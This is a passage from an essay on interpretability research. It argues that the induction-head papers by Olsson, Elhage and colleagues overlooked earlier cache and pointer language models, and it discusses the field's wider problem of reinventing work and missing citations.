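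They then trained larger models, most of them only once. The average benchmark score rose from 36.5 to 38.6 at 2.9 billion parameters and from 38.1 to 38.8 at 19 billion. It is less clear that induction caused these gains. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 sets of keys and values, and after training, 17 of them combined mainly the previous token's key with the current token's value, as induction requires. About 32 would have done so at the random starting values, so training moved more sets out of this arrangement than into it. Most sets took the key and value mainly from the same token. A model may need only a few induction heads, but the rest of the shifting must serve some other purpose or have little effect.

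In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) added a hand-built induction head to an n-gram model, aiming for a language model that needs little compute and whose predictions people can trace. The 2025 conference version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, describes a module that searches the input for exact matches and for similar passages, using a neural network to measure similarity. The exact search does the same job as the IBM cache of 1991, and the search for similar passages is close to what Grave and colleagues did with an LSTM's hidden states.

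## Whether the induction-head papers credited this work

Olsson and colleagues list 51 references, none of them about caches or pointers. Kuhn, Grave and Merity are all absent, and the oldest dated entry is from 2010, more than twenty years after Kuhn's thesis. Urvashi Khandelwal appears once, as a co-author of a 2019 study of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Three of her co-authors on the nearest-neighbour language model also appear, Omer Levy for the same BERT study and Mike Lewis and Luke Zettlemoyer for other papers. The list therefore includes four of the researchers who had suggested that transformers learn to do what a neural cache does, but it omits the paper in which they suggested it, as well as the 2018 perturbation study.

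The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues has a long related-work section that includes vision networks, attention heads, the mathematics of transformers and visualisation tools. None of its headings concerns copying or how earlier language models used their context. The paper does credit language research on other points. Its term "skip-trigram", for a pattern that links an earlier token to the present and next ones, comes from the "skip-gram" of a well-known method for learning word vectors. It also describes LSTMs as a precursor of the transformer's practice of adding each layer's output to a running total.

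### The earlier work they do discuss

Both papers compare induction heads mainly with other attention heads. Elhage and colleagues trace the study of attention patterns in transformers to visualisations by Llion Jones, and mention later papers that matched heads with grammatical structures. This literature had already described previous-token heads, which make up half of the two-head induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that many transformers form these heads, and cite two papers from 2019, including the BERT study that Khandelwal and Levy co-wrote.

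Elhage and colleagues say their work differs from these papers mainly in its goal. They wanted "an end-to-end mechanistic account", whereas the earlier papers described attention patterns. They also concede that most of their mathematical observations were not new. For example, a 2021 paper by Dong and colleagues had already divided a transformer into separate paths in the same way.

That reasonably answers the claim that earlier researchers had already catalogued attention heads, but it doesn't settle how induction heads relate to caches. Kuhn and Jelinek could fully explain how their caches worked because they had designed them. The later question was whether a trained network does something similar.

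Olsson and colleagues come closest to the older copying methods in a short passage on translation. They had found an induction head that matched corresponding words in different languages and knew of nothing quite so general in earlier research. But they noticed a resemblance to attention in a 2014 translation system and a 2015 speech recogniser.

When a system translating "she sings" into "elle chante" has produced "elle", it attends to "sings", the word it is about to translate. "Sings" follows "she", the counterpart of "elle", so the system is attending to the word after the counterpart of its latest word. An induction head does the same within a single text. Olsson and colleagues point out that diagrams of translation attention tend to hide this resemblance because they label each step with the word the system produces ("chante"), not the word it has just read in ("elle"). Attention then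 seems to link each word to its own translation, with no shift by one position.

Pointer networks, which the pointer sentinel model built on, adapted this kind of attention in 2015. The induction-head paper therefore cites earlier work that both transformers and pointer networks drew on, but not the line of work that used attention for copying.

The discussion of in-context learning comes equally close to the LSTM studies. Some of O'Connor and Andreas's experiments suggest that removing every word except the nouns can improve predictions, which is hard to explain with a theory based on which word directly followed another. Olsson and colleagues reply that this happened only in models retrained on the altered text, and that results seemed consistent with induction heads when models were trained on ordinary text and tested on altered text. Khandelwal and colleagues had used that second kind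 of test on an LSTM in 2018.

Xie and colleagues had also found that LSTMs outperformed transformers at in-context learning on artificial data from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and produces symbols that depend on the state. Olsson and colleagues suspected that this structure suits LSTMs. They expected transformers to do better on natural text, "with induction heads as a major explanation", and cited the 2020 comparison by Kaplan and colleagues. A reference to the 2018 study would have been most useful here, since it had measured what an LSTM does with natural text.

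### The wider complaint about reinvention

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Researchers in language processing have often complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers repeat their work without knowing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, attribute this to a historical accident. Chris Olah, the senior author of both induction-head papers, introduced the term in 2020 while studying vision networks. He wanted to distinguish his approach from the usual way of interpreting those networks, which was to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction.

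Tracing circuits was new in computer vision, but when the group turned to language models in 2021, language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016. They had had a workshop on the subject since 2018 and a track at their main conference since 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the group's methods and goals were a direct continuation of this research.

The two communities also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most work in mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs and forums or circulated in chat groups, and some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Reading lists in popular guides to the field often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

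Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of misplaced credit involving activation patching, which tests part of a network by replacing its activity on one input with its activity on another. In his guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both induction-head papers, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are fairly generous to the induction-head work. They write that earlier researchers had described individual heads with predictable behavior, and that the induction-head work went further by interpreting how pairs of heads interact. I think this is right as a comparison with earlier studies of attention. The previous-token head was already known, and the new finding was that a later head uses its output to decide where to attend.

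Some researchers reserve the word "mechanistic" for an account of the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that induction heads are only one component under this definition, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to a token to predicting it. But Elhage and colleagues aimed for an "end-to-end" explanation and traced both steps in some detail in a two-layer network without feed-forward layers, so the objection applies mostly to larger models.

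Nobody seems to have made the complaint about caches or pointers in particular. The main text of "Mechanistic?" mentions neither. It quotes social media posts by several critics, and the posts with a clear subject are about other things, such as reading information out of hidden states or representing a word's meaning by the words that appear near it. Yoav Artzi's post is about the second of these, though he later co-wrote the copy-paste paper that compares its design to the pointer sentinel model. The induction-head paper discusses Jacob Andreas's work with O'Connor at length, but his joke was about the yearly reinvention of probing, the practice of training small classifiers on a network's internal vectors.

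One likely reason is that these critics were defending earlier work on interpretability. Caches and pointers were ways to improve predictions, and few of the people who built them were trying to explain a network, so a history of interpretability can naturally leave them out.

Different names also make the overlap harder to notice. Induction heads are named after the inductive inference that if B followed A earlier in the text, it will probably follow A again. Someone who searched for earlier work on "induction" in language models would be unlikely to find Kuhn's cache. Olah's group had met this problem before. It called neurons that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic", while other researchers had been studying closely related problems since 2012 under the name "entanglement".

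The induction-head papers' new framing had some value, because it connected a copying rule with the way large models adapt to their prompts, which the cache literature could hardly have addressed. Some AI safety researchers consider such reframing valuable even when it duplicates some earlier work. But a paper can reframe an old problem and still cite the earlier work, so the value of reframing explains the new vocabulary better than the missing references.

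### Did the authors know about caches and pointers?

We can't tell from the reference lists whether Olsson and colleagues knew of this earlier work. Their 2022 paper has 26 authors, including several who had built large language models at OpenAI, and it would be surprising if none of them had heard of neural caches or pointers. They were also in contact with the wider field, since they thank Sam Bowman and Percy Liang, two established language-processing researchers, for detailed correspondence.

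The discovery seems to have come from examining networks. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Olah noticed a bump in the training loss of a two-layer model, looked into which predictions had changed most during it, and made the connection with in-context learning. None of these steps required knowledge of caches. Someone who knew about neural caches could also have not thought of them while studying attention heads, especially since adding one helped transformers so little.

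Reviewers from language modelling might have connected induction heads to the earlier cache models. The group published both papers on its own website and invited comments on the second from outside researchers who were already investigating induction heads. Those comments, which were useful for checking the result, include Adam Scherlis's tests at Redwood Research and a report by Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, who found likely induction heads in publicly available models such as GPT-2. Neither comment discusses earlier copying methods. By contrast, a reviewer of the 2017 unbounded cache paper had complained that the submission lacked a comparison with the neural cache.

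The website also made later additions easy. Elhage and colleagues corrected a faulty diagram, and Olah added a summary of related research in February 2023, but it covers only work that came after the paper. I see no sign that the researchers deliberately withheld credit. The simplest explanation is that they looked for predecessors among studies of what attention heads do, which did not include the work on caches and pointers.

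### What the references would have changed

The novelty claims in the 2022 paper are narrower than its reputation might suggest. Olsson and colleagues believed they had given the first mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning, meaning an abrupt change in what a network can do, and the first link between a network's overall loss curve and the circuits inside it. Neither claim is about who first predicted text by finding an earlier match, so citing Kuhn or Merity would not have weakened either.

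Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis is closer to the older work. They propose that large models contain heads that complete patterns by similarity, which they call a "nearest neighbor" version of pattern completion. Given A\* B\* … A, such a head predicts B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. The neural cache had already implemented part of this, although it can only return the exact word that followed the similar context. If the induction-head work had cited the 2019 suggestion that attention learns such lookups by itself, it would have read partly as evidence for an existing conjecture.

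The older methods could also have supplied a test. If induction heads do what a neural cache does, then adding a cache to a network should help much less once the heads have formed. Olsson and colleagues could have added a cache to each saved snapshot of their small networks and watched whether its benefit shrank during the phase change. None of their six arguments uses a comparison of this kind. It would have measured the overlap directly, though it wouldn't have replaced the ablations, because a cache might become less useful for other reasons. A bigram cache on the same text would also have shown how much of the gain over a long context can come from exact matching.

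Goodman's results are relevant to a finding that puzzled Olsson and colleagues. After the phase change, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in models of every size, however much longer they trained. Larger models predicted better, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens of a text. The constant drop seemed strange because a better model starts from a lower loss, so one might expect further improvements to be harder to find.

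In Goodman's count-based models, the benefit of looking back at the article did shrink with more training text. Goodman compared models with and without a cache, while Olsson and colleagues compared positions in a text, so the two measurements are not equivalent. Still, the contrast suggests that a transformer must keep learning new ways to use its context as its general predictions improve, because a fixed copying rule would contribute less and less. Olsson and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that the later gains represent harder predictions, but they had no fixed copying rule to compare against.

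The 2018 perturbation study might have changed how the induction-head papers described LSTMs. A reader told that induction heads are a major reason transformers use context better than LSTMs could assume that LSTMs don't copy at all. The study had shown that they do, though mostly from nearby text. A more precise claim would have been that induction heads let transformers copy from further back and in the right order.
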